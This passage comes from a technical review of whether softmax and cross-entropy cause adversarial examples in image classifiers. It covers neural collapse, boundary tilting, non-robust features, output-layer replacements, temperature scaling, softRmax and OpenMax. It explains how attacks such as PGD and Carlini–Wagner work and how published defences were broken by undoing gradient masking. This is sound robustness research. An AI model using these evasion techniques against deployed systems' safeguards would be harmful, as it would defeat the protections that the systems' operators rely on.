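For the standard network, the boundary along the tenth direction was almost as close as the one along the first. Random mixtures of the 50 directions usually led to a nearby boundary too. These measurements suggest that adversarial examples occupy large connected regions, not the rare pockets scattered through the input space that Szegedy and colleagues had proposed.

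Paiton and colleagues trained networks of two architectures, one much larger than the other, and paired each standard network with an adversarially trained one that had the same architecture, including the output layer. They found that the training method affected the distance and curvature of the decision boundary far more than the architecture or the test accuracy did. Changing the training images can therefore undo much of whatever softmax contributes to small margins.

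### Neural collapse

If training continues long after a network has fitted all its training images, the features of each class tend to converge on a single centre. The centres spread out until they are all equally far from their common average and from one another. With ten classes, any two centres are 96 degrees apart as seen from that average. The weight vectors of the final layer line up with the centres, and the network in effect assigns each image to the class with the nearest centre. Papyan and colleagues described this pattern in 2020 and called it *neural collapse*.

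Neural collapse is awkward for Pang and colleagues' argument that softmax with cross-entropy spreads features too thinly. Prolonged training with this loss does produce dense, well-separated clusters, at least for the training images. (Test images don't collapse in the same way.)

In *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested whether such clusters protect a network. They trained two kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 400 epochs, then attacked the training images with PGD, which could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The attack reduced accuracy to zero, although random noise of a similar size hardly disturbed the clusters.

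The attacked features mostly ended up close, in angle, to the centre of a wrong class, which Su and colleagues call "cluster leaping". This is a little surprising, because the attack was designed only to raise the loss for the correct class, not to target a particular wrong one. Since the features already resemble those of another class when they reach the final layer, a classifier that picked the nearest centre, with no softmax, would usually make the same mistake. For these networks, most of the damage happens before the output layer, although the loss may have helped to shape the earlier layers.

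The damage also builds up from layer to layer. Su and colleagues computed class centres at each layer and assigned attacked images to the nearest one. In the early layers, this gave the correct class about 40% of the time for images that the whole network misclassified. In *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) based a defence on a similar observation. Their method measures how similar an image's features are to the class centres across several layers. If the similarity is low, it treats the image as adversarial and chooses the class by a vote among three middle layers. On CIFAR-10, a standard network had 92.2% accuracy on ordinary images and 4.9% on attacked ones. The voting method had 80.0% and 46.1%, and adversarial training had 78.5% and 50.7%.

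The result shows that this attack leaves much of the information in the middle layers intact, but Sun and colleagues go too far in taking it as a sign that ordinary networks are inherently robust. Their attack targeted the network's final output and ignored the middle layers that did the voting. They also used attacked images to set the detection threshold and pick the layers. An adaptive attacker could target the middle layers directly, as later attacks on OpenMax target a network's internal features.

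Su and colleagues also examined two ways of training robust networks. Adversarial training produced neural collapse, with the features of ordinary and attacked training images clustering around the same centres. The other method, TRADES, adds a penalty to the cross-entropy loss when a small change to an image alters the network's output probabilities. It also made networks robust, but their features were about ten times less collapsed. Tight clusters are therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for robustness.

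Both methods keep softmax and calculate their losses from its output. Variants of them have long held most of the top places on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks more than 120 classifiers by their accuracy under a standard set of white-box and black-box attacks. Networks with softmax can evidently come close to the best robustness achieved on these tests. But even the best robustness is still modest, as the adversarially trained network's 36.3% in the table shows, so these results don't rule out a better output layer.

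### Confidence after the label has changed

Claim 4, about amplification, works better as an explanation of confidence. Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019), in *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, followed 1,000 adversarial examples through 100 steps of two attacks on an ImageNet network. The average confidence in the wrong class reached 100% after a few steps, but the logits kept growing, as they had for the altered photographs of the arctic fox.

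This hidden growth matters because pushing an example further can make it more useful to an attacker. In 2018, Ozbulak and colleagues made adversarial examples on one ImageNet network and tested them on another. The examples kept getting better at fooling the second network long after the first network's confidence in them had stopped changing.

Softmax can also make a strong attack look weak. If the attacker raises two wrong logits together, the two classes split the probability. Logits of (100, 99.6, 0) give the top class a probability of only 0.60, although a logit of 100 is far higher than any that genuine images produce. In the experiments, confidence stayed near 0.6 while the attack's success on the second network increased.

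In the 2019 paper, Ozbulak and colleagues proposed checking the logits instead. For each class, they found the range that covers the middle half of the top logits of correctly classified training images. They flagged an image if its top logit exceeded the upper end of that range by more than five times the range's width. This rule flagged no genuine images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. However, it can only catch attacks that continue well after they have succeeded, so an attacker who knows about the rule can evade it by stopping earlier. The defence is weak because it depends on secrecy, though Ozbulak and colleagues consider it unfair to assume that the attacker knows about it.

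In an early experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, training a digit classifier on FGSM examples reduced its error rate under that attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Its average confidence when it made a mistake fell much less, from 97.6% to 81.4%.

### Support vector machines and tilted boundaries

Softmax is not necessary for adversarial examples, since they also occur in classifiers without it. A linear support vector machine, for example, has no softmax and no class probabilities. It computes one score for an image and uses the score's sign to choose between two classes. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, trained linear support vector machines to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. With a moderate setting, they could make a classifier mislabel 99% of the test digits by moving each image a distance of 4.6, or about 0.16 per pixel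 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Changes of that size are easy to see. They also made sense to a human viewer, because they looked roughly like the difference between an average 3 and an average 7. Tanay and Griffin argue that this problem is much milder than the one in deep networks, where invisible, noise-like changes are enough to cause misclassification.

The machines became more fragile when Tanay and Griffin weakened the *regularisation*, which lets a classifier tolerate some training errors in return for a simpler boundary. At each of seven settings, they measured the angle between the weight vector and the line joining the two class averages. The angle grew from about 4 degrees to 83 as regularisation weakened, and the weight vector came to look like random noise. At the weakest settings, the training error approached zero and the test error rose, a sign of overfitting.

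An artificial task shows the problem more clearly. Every image had random noise in its left half, and its right half was black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learned to ignore the left half and had no adversarial examples. Changing its answer required turning the right half grey, at which point a person would also hesitate. Tanay and Griffin then replaced 5% of the images with pure noise. A classifier that could tolerate errors tilted its boundary by only about 3 degrees. One that had to fit every training image tilted its boundary so far that barely visible changes could flip its labels.

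This fragile machine had the largest possible margin in the usual sense, which is the distance from the boundary to the *nearest* training image. Putting the few noise images on the correct side forced the boundary close to the typical images as well. Nar and colleagues' differential training aims for the same kind of margin, so it may offer little protection when some of the training images are mislabelled or meaningless.

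Tanay and Griffin explain adversarial examples in general by such *boundary tilting*. Images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A boundary can tilt along a direction of little variation and come very close to the images, with almost no effect on accuracy. For example, if normally distributed data are a thousand times more spread out in one direction than in another, tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees along the narrow direction changes only 0.2% of the labels.

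The two-point example in the proofs about cross-entropy is an extreme case, since its second coordinate doesn't vary at all. The boundary tilted there because of how gradient descent on cross-entropy treats the bias, while in the support vector machines it tilted because of overfitting. The loss could therefore be one of several causes of boundary tilting. In deep networks, the boundary would have to tilt along many directions at once to match what Paiton and colleagues measured.

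### Linearity

Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation gives the output layer a smaller role in causing adversarial examples. If tiny changes in many pixels add up in the network's linear sums, they would affect any layer that takes the resulting logits as input.

Tanay and Griffin object that the original score also grows with the number of pixels, so the attack's effect relative to that score need not grow. They enlarged the digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a new support vector machine. It had the same 2.7% error rate as the first, and fooling it on 99% of the digits took about the same change per pixel, even though the images had 51 times as many pixels. In their artificial task with black and white halves, a linear classifier had no adversarial examples, even though the images had 10,000 pixels. So high dimension and linearity aren't sufficient on their own to cause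 adversarial examples.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, developed a method for finding every linear piece of a ReLU network along a straight line between two inputs. They used it to test the linear explanation's assumption about deep networks directly. The line between an image and its FGSM version crossed many pieces, typically more than a line of the same length in a random direction. This contradicts the strictest form of the linear explanation, which implies that both images lie on the same piece.

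Neighbouring pieces can have almost the same slope, so Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the way to the FGSM image. The gradients differed by more than 250% on average, so FGSM's linear approximation describes the network poorly over that distance.

Robust networks were also more linear. The same change in input crossed up to five times fewer linear pieces in adversarially trained networks, and Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training flattens the decision boundary. Both results are hard to reconcile with the idea that deep networks are fragile because they are too linear. Small changes in the input still add up, which explains how an attack can work on a linear classifier with badly placed weights. It doesn't explain why training produces such weights, which could depend on the loss.

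### Non-robust features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute adversarial examples to the data. They call a feature *useful* if it is correlated with the correct label, and *non-robust* if a small permitted change to the image can destroy or reverse that correlation. Fine patterns that people don't notice may help to separate cats from dogs in photographs. Training only for accuracy does nothing to stop a network from using these patterns, and an attacker can alter them without a person noticing.

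To test this, they built a training set whose labels looked wrong to people. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they picked a target class at random, made a small adversarial change so that a standard network assigned the image to that class, and relabeled it as that class. A picture might still look like a dog but carry the label "cat", with only the adversarial change to connect it to cats. They trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

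The new network got 63.3% of the test images right, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data and 10% for guessing. It learned something about real cats from the adversarial changes, so those changes cannot be meaningless quirks of one network.

The changes might have introduced faint traces of features that people can see, and Gabriel Goh found that such traces could account for a small part of the accuracy. A second version of the experiment addresses this. Ilyas and colleagues chose targets by a fixed rule instead of at random, so that every dog might be labelled "cat", for example. A network that learned what dogs look like from these labels would call real dogs cats, so visible features would lower its accuracy. The network still reached 43.7%. On a version of ImageNet with fewer classes, accuracy was 87.9% with random targets and 64.4% with the fixed rule.

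The same idea explains why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, since both have probably learned similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the relabelled images. Those that learned the most from the adversarial changes were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered the training images to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained network relied on. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with considerable robustness on the original test set. When they used a standard network to choose the features instead, the network trained on those images had almost no robustness. They conclude that adversarial vulnerability doesn't come from a specific training method.

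The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce a fairly robust network if the data are right. But making the altered images depended on earlier adversarial training, so they aren't available at the start. On ordinary photographs, the loss could still affect how heavily a network relies on non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues accept that there may be other causes, and mention that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't exploit useful features. Replacing softmax would not remove the non-robust features from the photographs, and training that rewarded only accuracy would still encourage a network with a different output layer to use them.

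## Controlled experiments that replace the output layer or the loss

A more direct way to test whether softmax contributes to adversarial examples is to train two networks that differ only in the output layer, then attack both. Li and colleagues did this in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* with two MNIST classifiers, each with fully connected layers of 784, 200, 200 and 10 units. One ended in softmax and was trained on cross-entropy. The other ended in ten independent sigmoids, each trained to output 1 for its own digit and 0 for the other nine, so its outputs did not have to sum to 1.

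When sigmoids replace softmax, training pushes the correct class's logit above zero and every other logit below zero, because a sigmoid's output is above 0.5 exactly when its logit is positive. The network can then give every class a low score. For example, logits of (2, 1, 0) and (−10, −11, −12) for cat, dog and horse have the same softmax probabilities, but the first set produces sigmoid outputs of 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50, while the second produces three outputs below 0.0001.

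Li and colleagues attacked both networks with FGSM at a range of strengths. The sigmoid network, which lacks the one-sum constraint, was less confident under attack, as their version of claim 1 predicts. It also kept more of its accuracy than the softmax network up to a strength of about 0.1, but it did worse at higher strengths, where its accuracy fell almost to zero.

They explain the crossing by two phases of an attack. A weak attack mostly lowers the probability of the correct class, and softmax must give that probability to the other classes, so the label flips sooner. A strong attack mostly raises the probability of a wrong class. Softmax must take that probability from the other classes, while a sigmoid output can rise on its own. This explanation of accuracy is doubtful, because the label depends only on which logit is largest, and neither output layer restricts the logits. The constraint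 can affect labels only through training or through the gradient that the attack follows. Each attack followed the gradient of its own network's loss, so the experiment can't separate the effect of training from the effect of the gradient.

Li and colleagues chose FGSM because it is fast and weak, and they worried that a strong attack would eliminate the difference between the networks. That makes the accuracy result hard to use. If PGD would reduce both networks' accuracy to zero, the output layer affects how easily a single step finds an adversarial example, not whether one exists. They also describe only one pair of networks, so the crossing might not appear with different starting weights.

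A companion experiment tested the linear explanation by varying the penalty on large weights. The accuracy curves crossed repeatedly, and only the confidence curves separated clearly.

### Distance-based heads and the shape of the data

Neither factor alone explained the lost accuracy, so Li and colleagues removed both from the final layer. Their replacement layer compares the image's features with a few stored patterns for each class. The similarity to a pattern is 1 for a perfect match and decays exponentially with distance. With one pattern per class, this similarity is the class's output. The outputs don't have to add up to one, and the layer has no weights that multiply the features. One version uses a fixed decay rate, and another learns it.

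Under FGSM, both versions kept more accuracy than the network with the ordinary output layer, and their confidence fell as the attack grew stronger. Li and colleagues conclude that linearity and the requirement that scores sum to one do more harm together than separately. To establish that, they would also need to test a network with distance-based scores that do sum to one, because the distances alone might account for the whole gain. Their closest experiment used the weight penalty, which shrinks the weights in every layer instead of replacing the last layer.

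The accuracy of the distance-based heads also levelled off as the attack grew stronger. A large enough change can turn any digit into any other, so a plateau usually means that the attack has stopped working. FGSM is prone to this because it uses a single gradient, computed at the original input, which becomes unreliable for large changes.

Their other experiments changed the task and kept the output layer the same. They trained nine networks on growing sets of digits, from 0 and 1 up to all ten. Robustness fell as they added classes, even when they held the number of training images at 10,000. The distance-based heads showed the same trend, so the harm from extra classes doesn't depend on softmax. In another test, they removed the CIFAR-10 training images that ten small networks had all failed to learn. A larger network trained on the rest was more robust but slightly less accurate on unperturbed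 images. This fits Tanay and Griffin's finding that a few noise images can tilt a whole decision boundary.

The clearest result came from three datasets with 11 classes each and the same number of images:

- In the "style" set, the classes were photo-editing styles. Two pictures in the same style often differed more than two pictures in different styles.
- The "content" set used 11 ordinary ImageNet categories.
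- In the "band" set, each class was random noise within its own range of brightness, such as 0 to 23 or 24 to 47.

The same architecture, trained from scratch on each dataset, was least robust on the styles and most robust on the bands, and making the bands overlap reduced robustness. The bands are an easy case because average brightness identifies the class, and an attacker has to shift that average by about 12 levels out of 255 to reach the next band. Still, all three networks had the same kind of output layer, and their robustness depended on how far apart the classes were relative to the spread within each class.

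Li and colleagues conclude that geometry is the more direct cause of adversarial examples, and that statistical factors such as the one-sum constraint magnify the problem, mainly by raising confidence. Their experiments consistently support the claim about confidence. They also show that geometry contributes to wrong labels, but a comparison under one mild attack can't rule out that softmax contributes too.

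### Differential training

Nar and colleagues changed the loss instead. Their method, differential training, grew out of their theorem about cross-entropy and margins and applies the loss to pairs of images from opposite classes. They trained a four-layer convolutional network to tell planes from horses in CIFAR-10, once with cross-entropy and once with differential training. Both versions fitted the training images perfectly. Accuracy on ordinary test images was 93.65% with cross-entropy and 94.65% with differential training.

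PGD fooled the cross-entropy network with small changes to the images. Against the differentially trained network, it failed on most training and test images unless it could make large changes. The differentially trained network also had much higher accuracy than the cross-entropy network under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that succeeds and can work directly on the logits.

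The difference is large, and it seems unlikely to come from a softmax output stuck at 1, the explanation that most often invalidates such results. For images x and x′ from opposite classes, the loss is (s(x) − s(x′) − 1)², where s is the network's score. This loss pulls the two scores to be exactly 1 apart, a gap too small to saturate a softmax.

The cause of the improvement is less clear. The theorem concerns differential training with a logistic loss, but the experiment used a squared loss. Nar and colleagues therefore changed both the loss and the training inputs, which were pairs of images instead of single ones. They suggest that squared error by itself favours networks that don't magnify small changes in the input, so ordinary squared error on single images might have done just as well. They don't report that comparison. They also tested only two classes and no attack designed for their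 loss. The experiment is good evidence that cross-entropy was a poor choice for this task, but it doesn't confirm the theorem's implication that the bias was to blame.

### Scoring classes by distance

Several replacements score each class by the input's distance to a centre, so that confidence falls with distance from the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this early on with their radial basis function network, which made no errors on random noise. Under FGSM with ε = 0.25, it misclassified 55.4% of handwritten digits, compared with 99.9% for their shallow softmax classifier. Its average confidence was 1.2% on the digits it misclassified, compared with 60.6% on ordinary digits.

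*Softmax-based Classification is k-means Clustering* adapts the idea to deep networks. Hess and colleagues took an ordinary trained network, computed the average features of each class, and continued training to pull each image's features towards its class average. The resulting *Gauss network* outputs the Gauss confidence instead of the softmax confidence. An ordinary network typically classifies noise images with confidence above 0.9, whereas the Gauss network's confidence is close to zero.

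To test robustness, an attack changed a single pixel in each of 500 CIFAR-10 images. With one standard architecture, it fooled the network on 44% to 52% of the images before the conversion and on 13% to 18% after it. With another, the rate fell from 33–34% to 5–7%. Accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed. On MNIST, the Gauss network's accuracy under FGSM also fell more slowly.

Resistance to a single altered pixel is weak evidence of resistance to attacks that change every pixel slightly. The comparison is also unmatched because the Gauss networks had extra training. The tightly clustered networks that Su and colleagues tested did not withstand PGD, which is a reason to doubt that the Gauss networks would.

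### A loss without softmax, and gradient masking

Pang and colleagues built a training loss on the same principle and tested it with stronger attacks. They argue that softmax spreads features thinly because it lets the loss keep falling as features drift outwards. Their *Max-Mahalanobis centre loss* fixes a centre for each class before training, with the centres as far apart as possible, and penalises the squared distance between an image's features and the centre of its class. The trained network assigns each image to the class with the nearest centre. Pang and colleagues reported considerably better robustness, including under attacks they describe as adaptive, with little drop in ordinary accuracy.

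Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-attacked thirteen published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. They chose this loss to represent the many defences that replace softmax cross-entropy, and they don't accept that its original tests were adaptive.

The attack used in those tests was flawed. PGD normally follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which requires class probabilities. The original tests calculated these by applying softmax to logits equal to minus the distance to each centre. Tramèr and colleagues found that the largest logit was usually near 0 and the rest near −200. Softmax then gives each wrong class a probability of about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷, which is far too small for 32-bit arithmetic, so the computer stores the top probability p as exactly 1. The gradient for that class's logit has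 size 1 − p, which is then exactly 0, so the attack has no direction to follow.

This is a clear case of gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues first divided the logits by a large constant, which leaves the decision boundaries unchanged but makes the gradient usable again. Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 fell from 24% to 18%. They took this as a warning, because rescaling the logits should not make an attack more successful.

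They then ran an attack that did not use softmax. For each wrong class in turn, they changed the image to reduce the squared distance between its features and that class's centre. With no pixel changed by more than 0.031 (about 8/255), accuracy dropped below 0.5%. So a network trained without softmax or cross-entropy, on a loss designed to form compact clusters, was about as fragile as an undefended one. Claim 2 might still be true of cross-entropy, but replacing it this way did not produce useful margins.

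### Error-correcting codes

Verma and Swami (2019) replaced the output layer with a code that gives each class a string of zeros and ones, called a codeword. They trained a separate classifier to predict each position in the string. Suppose the codewords are 00000 for cat, 11100 for dog and 00111 for horse. Any two differ in at least three places, so if an attack flips one of the five predictions for a cat, 00000 is still the nearest codeword. Each classifier also divides up the classes differently, which is meant to keep a single change to the image from fooling many of them.

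According to Tramèr and colleagues, Verma and Swami reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, could change by up to 0.031. Tramèr and colleagues became suspicious because the reported accuracy was still nearly 40% when pixels could change by up to 0.5. A change of 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can exceed 10% accuracy on ten equally common classes. Verma and Swami had interpreted the same results as evidence against gradient masking, because accuracy fell rapidly as the attack grew stronger.

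The cause was a numerically very unstable chain of operations in the code. Each classifier's output went through a sigmoid, a logarithm and softmax, and the attack's loss then took another logarithm. Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoids and the first logarithm and switched to a loss that doesn't saturate, and accuracy fell below 20%. It fell below 5% when they attacked each of the nine wrong classes separately, from five random starting points, and counted any success along the way.

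*Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks* (2019) describes a later ensemble that trains all its classifiers together. The ensemble beat Verma and Swami's method by up to 17.4 percentage points on attacked CIFAR-10 images. This gain is hard to interpret because a better attack can reduce the accuracy of Verma and Swami's method from 57% to under 5%.

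### Softmax at a high temperature

A simpler change is to keep softmax and divide the logits by a constant, the *temperature*, before exponentiating them. At a temperature of 10, logits of (20, 10, 0) give the same probabilities as (2, 1, 0) at the usual temperature of 1. This seems like a good test of claim 4, that the exponential is at fault because it amplifies differences between logits.

In *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification*, Xuan, Yang and Li (2025) trained networks at several temperatures, then tested and attacked them at temperature 1. The table shows the accuracy of one architecture on CIFAR-10. Both attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8/255.

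| Training temperature | No attack | PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90.05% | 0% | 27.79% |
| 1 | 94.26% | 0% | 19.19% |
| 10 | 95.41% | 0.56% | 39.79% |
| 30 | 95.26% | 91.09% | 43.35% |
| 100 | 95.05% | 94.29% | 37.32% |

The high accuracies in the PGD column can't be a measure of robustness, because at a temperature of 100 the Carlini–Wagner attack, with the same limit on pixel changes, reduced accuracy to 37%. Even this figure is probably too high, since this version of the attack misses many adversarial examples. On the standard network, it reduced accuracy only to 19%, while PGD reduced it to zero.

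PGD probably failed for the same reason that the Max-Mahalanobis network was protected. With two classes, a probability of 99% requires a gap between the logits of 4.6 at a temperature of 1, but 460 at a temperature of 100. If training produces gaps that large and the temperature then returns to 1, the wrong class gets a probability of e⁻⁴⁶⁰ and the gradient vanishes. Xuan and colleagues write that running the attacks at a temperature of 1 avoids weakening the gradients, but by this arithmetic it weakens them. They do observe that the gradients are small and point towards all the wrong classes about equally. They also concede that their networks aren't robust to *targeted* attacks, which aim for one particular wrong class.

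Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, had already analysed this difference for defensive distillation, which trains a network at a high temperature on the outputs of another network, then uses it at a temperature of 1. They proved that this defence works well against untargeted attacks but is unsuitable against targeted ones. An untargeted attack raises the loss for the correct class, and the gradient of that loss is almost zero. A targeted attack lowers the loss for a wrong class, to which the network assigns probability q. The gradient with respect to that class's logit has size 1 − q, which is close to its maximum of 1 because q is practically zero, so even a targeted version of FGSM succeeds.

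They also argue that nobody can block targeted attacks without making a network untrainable, because training relies on the same gradients. This seems too strong, because adversarial training reduces what an attacker can achieve with a small change and doesn't need the gradients to vanish.

Xuan and colleagues also combined adversarial training with a temperature of 70, which raised accuracy under PGD from 42.63% to 49.16%. But a high temperature makes PGD less effective, so it is the wrong attack for judging this improvement.

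### Replacing the exponential

Wang and Loog (2022), in *Enhancing Classifier Conservativeness and Robustness by Polynomiality*, removed the exponential itself. They start from the fact that softmax is equivalent to placing a bell curve at a fixed point for each class in the space of logits, and comparing the heights of the curves. The point for class i is eᵢ, which has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. A bell curve falls off exponentially. Their *softRmax* uses one over the squared distance instead, which falls off much more slowly. For a logit vector z, it gives class i the probability

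pᵢ = (1/‖z − eᵢ‖²) / (1/‖z − e₁‖² + … + 1/‖z − eₙ‖²).

| Logits | Softmax | softRmax |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.576, 0.212, 0.212 | 1, 0, 0 |
| (2, 1, 0) | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.545, 0.273, 0.182 |
| (20, 10, 0) | more than 0.9999, less than 0.0001, almost 0 | 0.347, 0.333, 0.320 |
| (−10, −11, −12) | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.335, 0.333, 0.332 |

With softRmax, confidence is highest when the logits match one of the fixed points, and the probabilities approach an even split far from all of them. The probabilities still add up to one, and the class with the largest logit still gets the highest probability. Comparing softmax with softRmax therefore tests the exponential and its effect on training, but not the effect of forcing the network to choose one of the known classes.

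Wang and Loog give two reasons to expect a softRmax network to be robust. The first is a larger margin. A softmax network can lower its loss by scaling up its weights, but a softRmax network has to keep its logits near the fixed points, so it can only improve by moving the boundary away from the images. The second is that an attacker who follows the gradient may push an image outwards into the region where all classes are nearly equally probable, which raises the loss without changing the predicted label.

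They argue that this second effect is not gradient masking, because the loss surface is smooth and just slopes in a direction that doesn't help the attacker. But if a different direction would change the label, the adversarial example still exists and the gradient doesn't lead to it, which is what gradient masking usually means.

*Analysis and exploration of polynomial activation function* (Ingendaa, 2024), a bachelor's thesis that Loog supervised, repeated the experiments. The table gives accuracy in both studies under FGSM iterated for ten steps.

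| Dataset and attack strength | Wang and Loog: softmax | Wang and Loog: softRmax | Ingendaa: softmax | Ingendaa: softRmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 53.49% | 69.73% | 92.25% | 59.32% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.02% | 33.94% | 43.77% | 12.21% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.1 | 10.39% | 44.25% | 6.32% | 50.97% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.3 | 4.83% | 18.11% | 0.60% | 21.76% |
| CIFAR-100, 0.1 | 1.94% | 9.06% | 2.24% | 8.96% |

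Ingendaa reproduced softRmax's advantage over softmax on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, although Ingendaa's network was pre-trained and Wang and Loog's was not. On MNIST, Ingendaa found that softmax did better.

Several other results suggest that much of the advantage is gradient masking. Wang and Loog devised an attack that doesn't use the network and moves each image away from the average image of its own class and towards that of another. On MNIST, this attack reduced softRmax's accuracy to about 48%, while a targeted attack that used the network's gradients reduced it only to 52%. The second attack should have done more damage, because it had full knowledge of the network. Wang and Loog take the result as evidence that the outer region protects the network, but it does so only against attackers who follow the network's gradients.

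Ingendaa found the same pattern on CIFAR-10. The softRmax network kept 50.57% accuracy against a targeted attack that used its own gradients, but only 41.18% when the attack came from a substitute network. The softmax network's figures were 12.30% and 44.09%. So against an attacker who couldn't see the gradients, softRmax had no advantage. Raising the number of steps in the iterated attack from 10 to 50 halved softRmax's accuracy, from 51% to 26%. Ingendaa reads the remaining lead over softmax, which had under 1%, as a sign that softRmax doesn't depend on masking. But the drop means that ten steps were far too few, and more might reduce the accuracy further. (Wang and Loog did find that it levelled off in their own tests, well above that of softmax.)

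Ingendaa also measured how large a change an attack needs, as a fraction of the size of the image. On MNIST, DeepFool, which follows gradients, needed an average of 0.193 for softRmax and 0.153 for softmax. The *Boundary Attack*, which uses only the predicted label, starts from an image that the network already gets wrong and moves it gradually towards the original. It needed 0.104 for softRmax and 0.132 for softmax. The numbers come from different samples of images, but the results suggest that DeepFool overestimated softRmax's margin by almost a factor of two, and that softRmax's true margin was no larger than softmax's.

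SoftRmax may still be a real improvement on colour photographs. DeepFool works on the logits and doesn't pass through softRmax, yet on CIFAR-10 it needed changes about five times as large as for softmax. Ingendaa couldn't get the Boundary Attack to finish on CIFAR-10, where softRmax looks best, so this result lacks the check that exposed the problem on MNIST.

### What a convincing experiment would need

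The two networks in a comparison should differ only in the output layer or the loss. They need the same data, otherwise the same architecture, the same amount of training, and similar accuracy on ordinary images. The experimenter should also repeat the training from several sets of starting weights. Isolating one difference is difficult because changing the output layer often changes other things too. Xuan and colleagues point out that a temperature of 100 also divides the gradients by 100, so the network takes smaller steps in training. Each version may therefore need its own learning rate for a fair comparison.

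Each network also needs an adaptive attack. For a new output layer, the attack could try each wrong class in turn, either raising its logit above the correct class's or moving the features towards its centre. An attack that uses no gradients is a useful check on the gradient-based attack, which it should never beat. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends scoring each image by the attack that works best on it. If two attacks each fool half of the images, accuracy is 50% under either one alone but could be zero against an attacker who tries both.

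Li and colleagues argue that greater robustness under a defence does not prove that the problem it was meant to fix caused the adversarial examples, since the defence may help in some other way. An experiment should also test whether robustness falls when the problem is more severe. They did this for geometry by including the editing styles, whose classes overlap more than those of ordinary photographs, but they had no such test for the constraint that softmax outputs sum to one.

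The low temperatures in Xuan and colleagues' experiments incidentally test the effect of the exponential. A temperature of 0.1 multiplies the differences between logits by ten. The PGD results can't show any harm from this, because accuracy was already zero at a temperature of 1. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, the lower temperature raised a convolutional network's accuracy on all three datasets but reduced a transformer's accuracy on the two it was tested on. Measuring the smallest input change that fools each network, instead of accuracy at one fixed limit, would avoid the zeros and might give a clearer answer.

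Softmax outputs always sum to one, so the strength of this constraint is hard to vary directly. One could instead train a network with independent sigmoid outputs, penalize any difference between their sum and one, and increase the penalty in steps. If the constraint causes wrong labels, and not just excessive confidence, the smallest input change that fools the network should shrink as the penalty grows.

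## How OpenMax computes a probability for unknown inputs

Unlike softRmax and the other softmax replacements tested in controlled experiments, OpenMax needs no retraining. It keeps all the weights of a network already trained with softmax and cross-entropy, and changes only how the logits are converted to probabilities. A small change to an image therefore alters the logits exactly as much as before. If OpenMax helps against adversarial examples, it does so mainly by rejecting them as unknown.

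Bendale and Boult built OpenMax on AlexNet, an early ImageNet network with a thousand classes. They treat an image's thousand logits as a point, the *activation vector* (AV), because the logits of related classes tend to rise together. A photograph of a hammerhead shark also produces high logits for other sharks, whales and large fish, but low ones for birds and baseballs. A fooling image can have a very high hammerhead logit without this pattern in its other logits. Softmax gives both images a high probability of being a hammerhead, but their AVs may be far apart.

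### Measuring how unusual an input is

OpenMax first computes a typical AV for each class. The *mean activation vector* (MAV) of class j, written μⱼ, is the average AV of the training images of class j that the network classifies correctly. In Bendale and Boult's example, the network correctly classifies 1,224 of a class's 1,300 training images, so the MAV is the average of those 1,224 AVs.

The next step is to measure the distance from each of these images to the MAV. One could reject any new input beyond some fixed distance, but classes differ in how widely their AVs spread, so a distance that is ordinary for one class may be extreme for another. OpenMax instead fits a separate curve to each class's largest distances, by default the largest 20. The curve is the cumulative probability of a *Weibull distribution*:

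Fⱼ(d) = 1 − exp(−((d − τⱼ)/λⱼ)^κⱼ) for d above τⱼ, and 0 otherwise.

Here τⱼ sets where the curve starts, λⱼ how far it stretches and κⱼ its shape. With τ = 10, λ = 4 and κ = 2, for example, F is 0 up to a distance of 10, then rises to 0.63 at 14 and 0.98 at 18. OpenMax treats Fⱼ(d) as the probability that an input at distance d is an outlier for class j. If the curve starts near the smallest of the 20 fitted distances, about 98% of the 1,224 images in the example have an outlier probability of almost zero.

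The choice of a Weibull curve comes from *extreme value theory*, the study of the largest and smallest values in a sample. Mahdavi and Carvalho (2021) state its central theorem in *A Survey on Open Set Recognition*. The theorem concerns the maximum of many independent draws from a distribution, suitably shifted and rescaled. If the distribution of this maximum approaches a non-trivial limit as the number of draws grows, the limit belongs to one of three families, called Gumbel, Fréchet and Weibull. One can therefore model extreme values without knowing the shape of the whole distribution. Bendale and Boult chose the Weibull family because earlier work had found that it fits the extreme scores of recognition systems.

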